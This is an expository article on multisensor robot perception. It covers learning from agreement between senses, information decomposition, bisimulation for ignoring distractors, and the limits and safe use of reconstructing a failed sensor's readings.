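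The framework can only choose among the faults on its list. If something else is wrong, the probabilities still add up to one, so the robot may become confident in the least bad of several wrong explanations. The framework also requires time and room to manoeuvre. A spacecraft can turn its camera while it stays in orbit, and a delivery robot can stop and look around, but a car that detects an apparent obstacle 20 metres ahead at motorway speed has less than a second to act.

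## Using agreement between senses to ignore irrelevant data

A sensor can work perfectly and still supply data that make a robot perform worse. Suppose the delivery robot has an arm and must pick up a parcel in front of an animated advertising screen. The camera shows the screen correctly, so a test for faulty readings would not reject the image. But the advertisement is irrelevant to where the parcel is, and a program that learned to grasp in front of one advertisement may reach for the wrong place when a different one is playing.

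Irrelevant data are accurate but useless for the task, so what is irrelevant to one robot can be essential to another. For example, a robot that checks whether advertising screens work needs to attend to the picture and ignore the parcel.

Redundancy can help a robot ignore irrelevant data in two ways. First, the robot can treat detection by several senses as a rough sign of relevance, even if nobody has told it what to look for. Suppose it is handling a parcel within view of a screen showing an advertisement. The camera shows the parcel's edges, the lidar measures its distance and the gripper feels its surface, but only the camera detects the advertisement. Second, the robot loses less by discarding a doubtful input. If the lidar can locate the parcel by itself, the robot can ignore the camera while the screen is flashing.

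### Learning from agreement

Ordinary training requires a person to supply the correct output for each example. *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (Becker and Hinton, 1992) showed how a network can learn from agreement instead. The network's small modules each received a separate but related part of the input, and training pushed their outputs to agree. Details present in only one module's input cannot produce agreement, so each module has to learn to detect something in the world that also affects the other modules' input.

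Becker and Hinton tested the idea on random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of images that each look like random dots but reveal a surface when a viewer compares them. Neighbouring patches contain unrelated dots but usually show nearly the same depth. The modules learned to output depth, although the network had no prior knowledge of a third dimension. Becker and Hinton suggested that modules could also learn this way from different senses, such as vision and touch.

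*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) describes two programs that taught each other to recognise the home pages of university courses among 1,051 web pages. One program used the words on a page, and the other used the words in links to it. Both started with 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each program labelled the four pages it was most confident about, and both then trained on the enlarged set.

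With this exchange, the two programs together misclassified 5.0% of the test pages, compared with 11.1% without it. The page program's error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link program's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. Always answering "not a course page" would have been wrong 22% of the time.

Blum and Mitchell also proved that a weak initial program can become arbitrarily accurate from unlabelled examples, if the task is learnable from noisy labels and the two views vary independently among examples with the same label. One program's mistakes then act as random noise in the other's training labels, which the other can average out. If the two views were identical, neither program could learn anything from the other. They conceded that complete independence between views is not very plausible, even for web pages.

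Co-training has been proposed for a robot that learns to recognise open doorways by camera, sonar and laser. The choice of which senses to pair would matter. Both a camera and a laser can register a clean glass door as an opening because light passes through it, so they could agree on the wrong answer. Sonar would help because glass reflects sound.

Two programs also agree perfectly if both always give the same output, whatever they receive. Contrastive learning prevents this empty agreement by including mismatched pairs in the training. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, analyse a version that would work as follows for the delivery robot. Half of the training pairs consist of a camera image and a lidar scan from the same moment, and the other half combine an image with a scan from a different moment. The program has to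 tell the real pairs from the false ones. The best possible program gives an image *x* and a scan *z* the score

$$f^*(x,z) = \log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose that the camera detects a parcel in 10% of moments, the lidar does so in 10%, and both do so in 8%. Chance alone would make them coincide in 1% of moments, so a pair in which both detect a parcel scores log 8, or about 2.1. The advertisement's colour has no connection with the lidar scan, so it adds log 1, or zero. A network that learns these scores has to represent the parcel but has no need to represent the advertisement.

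### What the redundancy assumption guarantees

Discarding what the senses do not share is safe only if they share what the task requires. Tosh and colleagues express this condition precisely. Let *X* be the camera's view, *Z* the lidar's view and *Y* the quantity to predict, such as the distance to the parcel. The best prediction from the camera alone is 𝔼[*Y*|*X*], and the best prediction from both is 𝔼[*Y*|*X*,*Z*]. The average squared gap between them is

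$$\varepsilon_X = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,Z]\big)^2\Big]$$

and *ε<sub>Z</sub>* is the corresponding gap for the lidar. The multi-view redundancy assumption is that both gaps are small, so either sense alone predicts *Y* almost as well as the two together.

Under this assumption, a roundabout strategy works well. The robot uses the camera image to infer what the lidar would detect, and then predicts the distance from that inference alone. Anything in the image that has no connection with the lidar drops out on the way. Tosh and colleagues prove that the average squared gap between this prediction and the best one from both senses is at most

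$$\varepsilon_X + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_X\varepsilon_Z} + \varepsilon_Z = \big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_X}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_Z}\big)^2$$

If each sense alone typically comes within 10 centimetres of the joint prediction, the roundabout one typically comes within 20.

Contrastive learning can achieve nearly the same result. The program scores a new image against *m* stored lidar scans, and a weighted sum of these scores predicts *Y* with an extra error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. The robot can learn the scores from unlabelled recordings and needs labelled examples only to set the weights.

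The same quantities measure how much accuracy the robot loses by discarding an input. If it ignores the lidar and makes the best possible use of the camera, its mean squared error rises by exactly *ε<sub>X</sub>*. Small gaps therefore justify using redundancy both as a sign of relevance and as a reason to ignore a doubtful sensor.

### Information that only one sense has

The assumption fails for a traffic light. Suppose the light is red half the time, and let *Y* be 1 if the robot should stop and 0 if it should go. The camera detects the colour, which determines *Y*, so *ε<sub>X</sub>* is zero. The lidar detects only the pole, so its best prediction is always 0.5 and *ε<sub>Z</sub>* is 0.25. The bound is then also 0.25, the same error as a robot that ignores the light and always predicts 0.5. Preserving the colour doesn't help with contrastive learning, because the same lidar scan matches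 red and green equally well.

In *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result. A representation that keeps only what two senses share loses all the information about the task that only one of them provides. In the traffic light example, the lost information is one bit, which is all the robot needs.

Real networks keep some unshared information. In a test by Liang and colleagues on artificial data, standard contrastive learning preserved about 12 bits of shared information and 4 bits of the information unique to each view. Their method, which learns shared and unique information separately, preserved about 10 bits of shared information and 7 bits of unique information.

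They also tested it on five collections of real data, including hospital records and television clips used to test sarcasm detection. Without labels, their method was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than standard contrastive learning. With labels, it was about 13 points more accurate than a contrastive method that also used labels. On sarcasm, which often depends on a facial expression or tone of voice, the gain was 2 points without labels and 17 with them. Preserving unique information is evidently much more useful when labels help the program identify which unique information matters.

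### Information that exists only in the combination

Some information is available only from both senses together. Suppose the robot needs to know whether an object is moving. Its gyroscope detects whether the robot is turning, and its camera detects whether the object's image has shifted. In a simplified case, the four combinations below are equally likely.

| Robot turned | Image shifted | Object moved |
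|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes, and the robot turned to follow it |

The object moved if exactly one of the two signals is "yes" (an exclusive-or). Both signals are needed to tell whether it moved, since either one alone leaves the probability at one half. The signals are also independent of each other, so a program that keeps only the information they share discards all the information in both.

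Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed separating these cases by dividing the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts: redundant information, which either source provides on its own; information unique to each of the two sources; and synergistic information, which only the combination provides. The traffic light's colour is unique to the camera, and the information about the moving object is purely synergistic.

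Their main numerical example has the following structure. The path ahead is clear, contains a bollard or contains a person, each with probability one third. A thermal camera responds only to the person, and a metal detector responds only to the bollard. To calculate the redundancy, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the two sources' contributions for each outcome and average the results:

$$I_{\min} = \sum_s p(s)\,\min_i I(S{=}s;R_i)$$

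Here *I*(*S*=*s*; *R<sub>i</sub>*) is the information that source *R<sub>i</sub>* provides about the outcome *s*. If there is a person, the thermal camera reduces three possibilities to one, which provides log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.585 bits. For the other two outcomes, it reduces three possibilities to two, which provides 0.585 bits. The metal detector provides 1.585 bits if there is a bollard and 0.585 bits otherwise. The smaller of the two contributions is 0.585 bits for every outcome, so the redundancy is 0.585 bits. Each sensor provides 0.918 bits on average, and subtraction gives the remaining parts.

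| Part | Bits |
|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.585 |
| Unique to the thermal camera | 0.333 |
| Unique to the metal detector | 0.333 |
| Synergistic | 0.333 |
| Total | 1.585 |

The synergy reflects the fact that only both sensors together can confirm that the path is clear.

Liang and colleagues use a simpler division without a separate term for synergy. For the moving object, it gives one bit of unique information for each signal and minus one bit of shared information. Williams and Beer explain such negative values as redundancy minus synergy, so the value can be zero when both are present in equal amounts.

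### The dispute over measuring redundancy

One objection to the figure of 0.585 bits of redundancy is that the two sensors rule out the same number of possibilities but not the same ones. The thermal camera rules out the person, and the metal detector rules out the bollard. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) gave a starker example in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*. Suppose a camera reports whether a light is red, a lidar reports whether the path is blocked, the two facts are independent, and the robot needs to know both. Each sensor provides one bit about a different fact, yet the formula of Williams and Beer gives one bit of redundancy and no unique information. An engineer who relied on it could conclude that the camera contributes nothing of its own.

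Harder and colleagues proposed an additional rule, the identity property. If the target is a copy of both sources, the redundancy must equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero here. Their own measure satisfies this rule for two sources.

No measure has won general acceptance. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches. The disagreement is partly unavoidable, because some attractive properties contradict one another. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no measure can have all three of the following:

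- No part is ever negative.
- Information about two facts equals the information about one plus the information about the other once the first is known.
- Relabelling the outcomes changes nothing.

Ordinary mutual information has all three. The number of parts is another obstacle, because it grows from four with two sources to more than 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> with eight.

The dispute is only about how to divide the total information among the sensors. Without a given sensor, the robot would lose the total minus what the other sensors provide, and this amount is the same under every measure. In the example with three outcomes, removing either sensor loses 1.585 − 0.918, or 0.667 bits. A designer deciding whether to discard an input can use that figure without resolving the dispute.

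### Distractors that every sense detects

Agreement also fails in the opposite direction, by keeping irrelevant data. Suppose a tram passes on the far side of a fence while the delivery robot drives along the pavement. The camera, lidar and radar all detect a large moving object and agree on its position and speed. The tram is irrelevant because it cannot leave its track. Contrastive learning would still represent it in detail, because it is one of the most useful cues for matching an image with a scan from the same moment. Wimsatt treated agreement between independent senses as a test of whether something is real. The tram passes that test, but the test does not establish whether the tram is relevant to the robot.

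Liang and colleagues try to remove information that two senses share but the task does not need. If labels are available, their method penalises whatever the senses still share once the label is known. Without labels, it uses copies of the data in which a designer has changed only what should not matter to the task. For example, when a picture of a car on a highway has the caption "The car is as fast as a cheetah," they flip the picture but do not crop it, because cropping could remove the highway, which is a clue to the car's speed. The designer's choice of changes therefore implicitly defines the task.

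### Defining relevance by rewards and consequences

Another approach defines relevance directly by the task and needs no second sense. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A bisimulation groups situations that are equivalent for this purpose. Two situations *s<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>j</sub>* may belong to the same group only if, for every action *a* and every group *G*,

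$$R(s_i,a)=R(s_j,a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(G\mid s_i,a)=P(G\mid s_j,a)$$

Two scenes can share a group only if they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of leading to each group next. Scenes that differ only in the advertisement behind the parcel can share a group.

This definition handles all three hard cases. Red and green lights stay in different groups if training penalises driving through a red one, because the same action then has different results. The gyroscope and camera signals stay distinct in combination if the agent receives both. Scenes with and without the tram can go in the same group, however many sensors detect the tram.

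*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) turned the definition into a training method called deep bisimulation for control (DBC). A network converts each image into a list of numbers, or code. Training makes the distance between two codes match the difference in reward plus a discounted difference between the predicted next codes. For two scenes that differ only in the advertisement, both differences are zero, so their codes should be the same.

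In a simulated highway test with 20 other vehicles, a car trained with DBC drove 179 metres on average. A car that learned directly from the images drove 123 metres, and one trained with DeepMDP, a related method, drove 107. But the DBC car's collisions were more violent than the DeepMDP car's, with an average intensity of 2,673 compared with 1,958.

DBC has not done well on harder tests. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared it with newer methods on six simulated control tasks, scored out of 1,000. Videos played in the background, the robot's colour changed and the camera moved. The background videos in the evaluation were not used in training.

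| Method | What shapes its representation | Mean score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DBC | Distances based on bisimulation | 68 ± 12 |
| DreamerV3 | Reconstructing the image | 277 ± 10 |
| CURL | Contrastive learning on altered images | 391 ± 22 |
| HRSSM | A newer form of bisimulation | 599 ± 58 |
| VIBES | Predicting rewards and its own next code | 701 ± 29 |

VIBES, a method from Freed and colleagues, trains its code to predict the reward and to predict the next code as accurately as a second network that has access to the agent's full history. If the second network does better, the code has lost useful information, and training adjusts the code. When Freed and colleagues trained their network to reconstruct images instead, its score fell to 417. Without the second network, VIBES still scored 606, more than any earlier method, so the second network accounts for only part of the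 advantage.

A network's code can satisfy the definition of a bisimulation and still include distractors, because a code that preserves everything also predicts rewards and consequences. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to discard irrelevant detail comes from the limited capacity of their code, which their theory does not cover.

In a second set of tests, a simulated arm worked in front of 88 different indoor scenes. To check what the code preserved, they found the five images whose codes were most similar to each image's code. When the arm was lifting a cube, only 8% of these neighbours had the same background under VIBES, against 41% under DreamerV3. Chance would give about 1%. But DreamerV3 scored 607 points on the task and VIBES scored 562, a difference that was not statistically significant. DreamerV3 used about three times as many learned parameters, so a large enough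 network may be able to store an unchanging background and still track the cube.

Relying on rewards is also a limitation. Zhang and colleagues found that a code learned for walking also worked for standing and running. They would not expect it to work for picking up objects, because the robot's reward never depended on objects. The robot would have to learn a new code, whereas a code that preserves whatever its senses share might already represent the objects.

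### Removing distractors before a robot acts

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *TAG* (Zhou, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found that in cluttered scenes, the arm often makes a plausible grasping movement but lands slightly off target or on the wrong object. *DTP* (2026) reports that every model tested succeeded less often when it gave more attention to irrelevant parts of the image. Removing those parts from the model's internal representation improved success, which is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation alone.

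The instruction can define what is relevant. For "put spoon on towel", *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) keeps the spoon, the towel and the robot's arm in the image and replaces distracting objects with background. The vision-language-action model then acts on the cleaned image without retraining. In *LENS* (2026), a vision-language model chooses the relevant objects and an image generator paints out the others before the vision-language-action model π-0.5 acts. In that experiment, the simulator supplied the exact position of every object. A real robot would have to find the objects itself and could make mistakes.

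*StageCraft* (2026) argues against removing everything that looks like a distractor, since a model may already handle most of it. Its method uses the model's past successes and failures to find the objects that cause problems, and changes the scene as little as possible.

Zhou and colleagues compare the model's output for two images, the original and a copy with the object erased. Suppose the model moves the gripper 3 centimetres to the left with a cup in view and 1 centimetre without it. The 2-centimetre difference is the cup's influence, and the method strengthens it, for example by moving the gripper 4 centimetres to the left.

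Other methods deal with distractors during training. Some robot models learn from videos that have no record of the actions, so they infer what action would explain the change from one frame to the next. A person walking past can corrupt this inference. *Segment to Focus* (2026) therefore trains the model to predict only the part of the image inside a mask around the agent. In *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026) told a vision-language model to ignore distractors and used its description of each scene as the training target. This raised success on a set of simulated manipulation tasks with distractors by up to six times. The choice of vision-language model made a large difference, and some newer models did worse than older ones.

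Erasing objects carries a risk that ignoring a poster does not, because an object that is irrelevant to the instruction can still be in the arm's way. If the program paints out a wine glass beside the spoon, the model plans the arm's movement through what looks like empty space. A depth sensor could stop the arm before it hits the glass, as long as the filter does not also remove the glass from the depth data.

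## Working without a missing input and reconstructing it

When mud covers the delivery robot's lidar and the software has rejected its readings, the robot can work from its remaining sensors alone, or it can estimate what the lidar would have measured and use that estimate instead, which is called reconstruction. Neither method can recover more information about the missing input than the remaining sensors provide.

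### The limit on reconstruction

Suppose that the camera and the lidar both measure the distance to the nearest obstacle. Over many scenes, each sensor's readings are normally distributed with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the two sets of readings have a correlation of *ρ*. If the lidar fails and the camera reads *x*, the best estimate of the lidar reading is

$$\hat{y} = 20 + \rho\,(x - 20)$$

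and the standard deviation of the error that remains is

$$\sigma_{\text{left}} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

where *σ* is the original 5 metres.

| Correlation *ρ* | Share of the standard deviation left | In metres | Average reconstruction when the lidar would have read 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 14% | 0.7 | 10.2 m |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2.2 | 11.9 m |
| 0.5 | 87% | 4.3 | 17.5 m |
| 0 | 100% | 5.0 | 20.0 m |

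With a correlation of 0.5, reconstruction removes only 13% of the uncertainty. It also pulls unusual values towards the average, as the last column shows, so it tends to place an unusually close obstacle too far away.

A better network can approach this limit but cannot beat it. Adding working sensors can help, because *ρ* is then the correlation between the missing reading and the best prediction from all of them. The correlation also depends on conditions, so a value measured by day may greatly overstate how well the camera can replace the lidar at night.

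### What can fill the gap

A robot can draw on four sources to estimate a missing lidar reading.

| Source | What it contributes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Another modality | The camera estimates distance from the bollard's apparent size | Anything the camera cannot detect, such as a grey bollard against grey paving |
| The recent past and a motion model | The last good distance, minus how far the robot has rolled since | Anything that has moved or arrived since |
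| A stored map | The recorded position of the bollard | Anything new since someone made the map |
| Learned regularities | Pavements usually continue, and bollards often stand in rows | Anything unusual |

Only another modality provides current information about the scene. The other three can be accurate for things that don't move, but they go out of date at different rates. The robot's estimate of the distance to a bollard worsens slowly as small errors in the wheel counts add up. A pedestrian who walks at up to 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 3 metres of the last known position after two seconds.

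### How people fill in missing sounds

In 1970 the psychologist Richard Warren played listeners the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city." He had replaced the first "s" in "legislatures" with a cough. According to *Missing phonemes are perceptually restored but differently by native and non-native listeners*, the listeners reported that all the speech sounds were present and could not tell exactly where the cough was. This effect is called phonemic restoration. When Warren left a silent gap instead, listeners located it accurately, as *Phonemic restoration in Alzheimer's disease and semantic dementia* notes.

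Listeners fill in missing sounds using sources of information similar to the robot's. One is knowledge of the language, since "legislatures" is a word and "legi-latures" is not. Another is context, which can come after the gap. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* describes an experiment in which listeners heard "deli", then noise, then either "ery" or "eration". The ending alone could determine whether they heard a "v" or a "b" in the noise.

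According to *Perceptual restoration of locally time-reversed speech*, people restore a missing sound only if noise could have covered it, which requires the noise to be at least as loud as the sound. A silent gap gives no reason to think that a sound was there. A robot needs a similar rule so that it fills in missing lidar echoes when mud blocks the sensor, but not when the sensor points at open sky.

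Leonard, Baud and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex*, recorded brain activity from electrodes that surgeons had placed on patients' brains to locate the source of seizures. The patients heard words in which noise replaced one sound. One such recording sounded like "faster" on some occasions and "factor" on others. Each time, the auditory cortex responded to the noise much as it responded to the real sound in whichever word the patient reported hearing.

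The recording was identical every time, so it could not have caused the difference. When the words were played without a surrounding sentence, about 76% of the time patients reported whichever word of the pair they had last heard intact. Brain activity before the noise began also differed depending on which word the patient would go on to report. Restoration is useful because the listener's guess is usually right in everyday speech. But the listener hears the guess as a sound, so a wrong guess is as convincing as a right one.

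### Filling in at the blind spot

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, because that part of the retina has no light-sensitive cells. People rarely notice the gap, even with one eye closed, because the brain fills it in from the surrounding image.

Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, tested whether people trust the filled-in part less. Participants saw two striped patches and chose the one with continuous stripes. The other patch sometimes had a small inset of stripes running the opposite way. Special glasses showed each patch to only one eye, so the centre of a patch could fall on that eye's blind spot, where an inset would be invisible.

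When both patches looked continuous, the sensible choice for someone asked to pick the continuous one was the patch outside the blind spot, because only the filled-in patch could contain a hidden inset. The 24 participants in the first experiment instead favoured the filled-in patch by about 15%. When Ehinger and colleagues asked another group to choose the patch with an inset, people favoured the patch outside the blind spot by about 8%, although again only the filled-in patch could contain a hidden inset.

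A general preference for one side of the visual field explains part of the effect. In a second experiment, people had a bias of about 7% towards patches on the same side as the blind spot but above it, compared with 12.5% at the blind spot.

People are overconfident about only some of what they fill in. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* reports low confidence when one object hides part of another. One possible reason is that people can see the object in front, so they can tell that they are guessing about what lies behind it, whereas nothing marks the edge of the blind spot.

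### Masked training

A network can learn to fill gaps by practising on complete recordings with parts hidden, a method called masked training. In *OctoSense*, Bisulco, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to 59 hours of driving data. Their network used an ordinary camera, a lidar, an event camera (which detects brightness changes at each pixel) and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation.

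1. The program takes 1.4 seconds of recording and divides each sensor's data into small patches, such as squares of an image.
2. A separate network, which Bisulco and colleagues trained beforehand, turns each patch into a short code. The codes have the same range for every sensor, which helps to balance learning among them.
3. The program hides an average of 80% of the patches from the two cameras and the lidar. The shares vary at random, so the network sometimes gets almost nothing from one sensor. A hidden patch of the scene stays hidden for the whole 1.4 seconds, so the network cannot copy it from the frame before.
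4. The network predicts the codes from the visible patches of all the sensors. The program compares its predictions with the real codes and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.
5. If a sensor fails later, the network treats all its patches as hidden. A decoder can turn the predicted codes back into sensor data, or other software can work directly from the network's internal description of the scene.

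Bisulco and colleagues illustrate the reconstruction of a missing sensor with several examples and leave a full treatment to future work, so their results do not establish how often such a reconstruction would be wrong.

They did measure how well the network estimates depth when a sensor is missing and no reconstruction replaces it. With all four sensors, the typical daytime error was 4.73 metres for distances between 3 and 200 metres. Removing the ordinary camera barely changed the error, to 4.70 metres. Removing the lidar raised it to 6.74 metres, slightly worse than the 6.38 metres of V-JEPA 2.1, an existing model that uses only camera images. At night, removing the lidar raised the error from 6.08 to 9.55 metres.

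The lidar could therefore replace the camera for this task, but not vice versa. The comparison somewhat favours the lidar because Bisulco and colleagues also used lidar scans to work out the correct depths. Still, the result fits the limit on reconstruction, since training the network to fill gaps did not give it precise distances that its other sensors had not measured.

In his research statement on incomplete perception, Mohan describes a related method, masked cross-modal pretraining, as a way for a network to reconstruct missing features from the remaining sensors. *Progressive Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Mohan, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2024) gives the details and introduces a network called ProFusion3D. For each training example, the program randomly picks either the cameras or the lidar and hides 70% of the patches in that data and 30% in the other, so a part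 of the scene hidden from one is often visible to the other.

ProFusion3D is pretrained on three tasks. It reconstructs hidden patches of the camera and lidar data, identifies random noise added to the visible patches, and predicts a property of each hidden patch that the other sensor can help with. For a hidden part of an image, it predicts depth, which the lidar measures. For hidden lidar points, it predicts brightness in the camera image. It then learns to detect objects from labelled examples.

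The pretraining clearly helped when labels were scarce. It raised the detection score from 52.3 to 56.8 out of 100 with a fifth of the labelled data, but only from 65.2 to 66.2 with all of it. The evidence that it helped with sensor failure is weaker. ProFusion3D did better than rival fusion networks when either the cameras or the lidar failed, but slightly worse than the best networks built for the remaining sensor alone. It had also received separate training for sensor failure, so the test does not show how much of its advantage came from masking.

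### Training a network to do without

The alternative is to train a network to work from any subset of its sensors without reconstructing the missing inputs. The simplest method is modality dropout, which removes all of a sensor's data from randomly chosen training examples, so the network has to learn to give a useful answer from the remaining sensors.

Dropout alone can fail badly. In *SiMO*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated cars that share what they perceive. Two existing fusion methods trained with dropout, BEVFusion and UniBEV, scored above 90 out of 100 with only lidar but zero with only cameras.

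Wen and colleagues identify two causes. First, the merged features are unlike those of either sensor, so the later layers cannot interpret one sensor's features alone. Second, a network takes longer to learn to locate objects from images than from lidar. Once the lidar part gives good answers, the camera part gets too little training to work alone.

SiMO deals with the second cause by training the parts in stages:

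- The camera and lidar parts each learn to detect objects separately.
- An extra module for each sensor learns to convert its features into a common form, while the part from the first stage stays fixed.
- The layers that merge the sensors train on both together.
- These layers then train further with dropout, which removes one of the sensors half the time.

SiMO deals with the first cause by adding the converted features together. If the lidar fails, its term drops out of the sum, and the later layers still receive features in a form they can use.

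The better version of SiMO scored 97.9 with both sensors, 97.1 with lidar alone and 69.6 with cameras alone. A comparable network built only for cameras scored 60.5. Training in stages was essential. When Wen and colleagues instead trained all the parts together and then applied dropout, the network scored zero on a stricter test with either sensor alone.

SiMO still lost more than a quarter of its score without lidar. Wen and colleagues note that it cannot overcome a "physical information bottleneck". For example, a car with a single camera view lacks the second viewpoint that would help it judge depth. They also warn that merging features by adding them may make SiMO more sensitive to strong sensor noise than methods that smooth the features as they merge them.

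### Reconstructing or ignoring: direct comparisons

Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Dynamic Modality Selection for Incomplete Multimodal Classification*, compared five methods that reconstruct missing inputs with four that ignore them. Neither group performed consistently better. Methods that ignored the missing input lost accuracy when it was the most informative one. Reconstruction became unreliable when little input remained, and it sometimes produced a convincing image of the wrong thing.

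Du and colleagues also developed DyMo, which reconstructs every missing input and then decides which reconstructions to use. The table compares three approaches on the same network design, though the first was trained differently from the other two. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the two heart conditions, where they measure how well the network ranks patients by risk, with 50 equal to chance.

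| Task and missing input | Ignore the gap | Use every reconstruction | DyMo selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in several image styles, 80% of images missing | 88.4 | 84.2 | 96.6 |
| Digits in two image styles and text, one image and the text missing | 82.5 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Photographs of faces, text missing | 87.3 | 86.7 | 95.2 |
| Photographs of cars, data table missing | 88.0 | 88.4 | 93.1 |
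| Coronary artery disease from heart scans, data table missing | 69.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| Heart attack from heart scans, data table missing | 72.2 | 74.9 | 71.6 |

Using every reconstruction gave worse results than ignoring the missing input in the first three tasks and better results in the last three. Selecting among the reconstructions did best in four of the six. None of the tasks involved a robot, so the table is better evidence that reconstructions need checking than that DyMo would work for a robot on a pavement.

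DyMo accepts a reconstruction if it makes the network more certain of its answer, adjusting for how typical the result is of its category. This is a reasonable check for blurred or contradictory reconstructions. But DyMo can accept a reconstruction that agrees with a mistaken first guess, since it has no correct answer to compare it with.

Better reconstruction often improves the final answer only slightly. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, compared methods for filling in missing values on 19 datasets and found that more accurate values made little difference when the prediction model was powerful. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) reports that, in a medical diagnosis test, two elaborate statistical methods did not consistently beat filling each gap with the average. A learned reconstruction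 beat the best of these three methods by only about one to two percentage points.

### Why a reconstruction is not another vote

The main objection to reconstruction is that it adds no new evidence about the scene. If *W* is the state of the world, *X* is the set of remaining readings and *g* is the reconstruction program, then

$$I(W; X, g(X)) = I(W; X)$$

The reconstruction adds no information about the world to the remaining readings, but it may put their information into a form that later software can handle. The program *g* also contains regularities learned in training, but these describe scenes in general and cannot show what has just rolled onto the pavement.

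Repairing a reading differs from reconstructing a missing one because a repaired reading still contains real measurements from its own sensor. The displaced thermal image that Wang and Qin realigned could therefore reveal a pedestrian whom the ordinary camera had missed, whereas a thermal image generated from the ordinary camera's picture contains no thermal measurements of the scene.

Treating a reconstruction as a real reading creates false confidence. Suppose the camera estimates the distance to a van as 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The lidar has failed, and a network uses the camera image to reconstruct a lidar reading of 20 metres. If the fusion program assigns this reading the lidar's usual standard deviation of 1 metre, it calculates a combined standard deviation of 0.89 metres, when the true figure is still 2 metres.

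The effect on voting is worse. If three independent channels are each wrong 1% of the time, their majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Suppose the lidar fails and its reconstructed verdict always matches the camera's. The camera then has two of the three votes, so the radar has no influence and the majority is wrong whenever the camera is, which is 1% of the time. The robot would be safer without the reconstruction, because the radar would disagree with the camera in 99% of the cases in which the camera is wrong, and the robot could stop.

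A generative model, which produces realistic data, can fill a gap in sensor data with a plausible scene that leaves out a real obstacle. Suppose one in 100 stretches of pavement has a bollard where no working sensor can detect it, and nothing else in the scene indicates that it is there. The most plausible reconstruction is always an empty pavement, which is right 99% of the time but misses every bollard.

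Averaging over the possibilities does not help either. If the lidar would read 20 metres on an empty pavement and 4 metres with a bollard, and the chance of a bollard is 1%, the average is 19.84 metres. The robot does not brake until the estimated distance falls to 1.2 metres, so it would drive on. Mohan warns that perception models often produce overconfident hypotheses of this kind, which cause planning failures.

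### Using a reconstruction safely

One approach is to pass the uncertainty on to later calculations. For the van, the fusion program should record that the reconstructed lidar reading shares the camera's error. Combining the two readings then correctly gives 20 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres. For the hidden bollard, the perception software should report a 1% chance of an obstacle instead of an empty pavement. If a collision costs €400, the average loss is €4, which easily justifies a few seconds of slower driving. This works only if the probability is about right, and a network is least likely to get it right in scenes unlike those it was trained on.

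The software can also mark the value as inferred. A voting program could then count only real measurements, while a mapping program could still use the reconstruction. Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that giving a model a record of which values were missing also improved its predictions, even when the values were missing purely at random. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) observes that researchers often judge methods for missing inputs by accuracy, without examining whether the models attribute their predictions to the inputs that were present.

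The mark is useless if the decision-making software ignores it. Ehinger and colleagues had earlier found from brain recordings that the brain retains some information about the lower precision of what it fills in at the blind spot, yet their participants still preferred the filled-in patch.

A robot can also slow down so that a larger error does less harm. Suppose the camera's distance estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres at close range, and the robot starts to brake when it estimates that an obstacle is 1.2 metres away. Allowing for an error of two standard deviations takes up 0.8 metres, which leaves 0.4 metres for stopping. The robot needs 0.75 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, so it has to slow to about 1.1 metres per second.

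Slowing down also gives the robot time to look again, and looking again is the only one of these responses that adds evidence. If the robot moves half a metre to the side, its camera gets a second view of the bollard, and the robot can estimate the distance from the shift between the two images. Mohan plans to develop robots that choose their viewpoints, sensors and movements to gain as much information as possible. Looking again requires a working sensor that can detect the obstacle, and a robot without one should stop.

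## Measuring how perception models cope with degraded input

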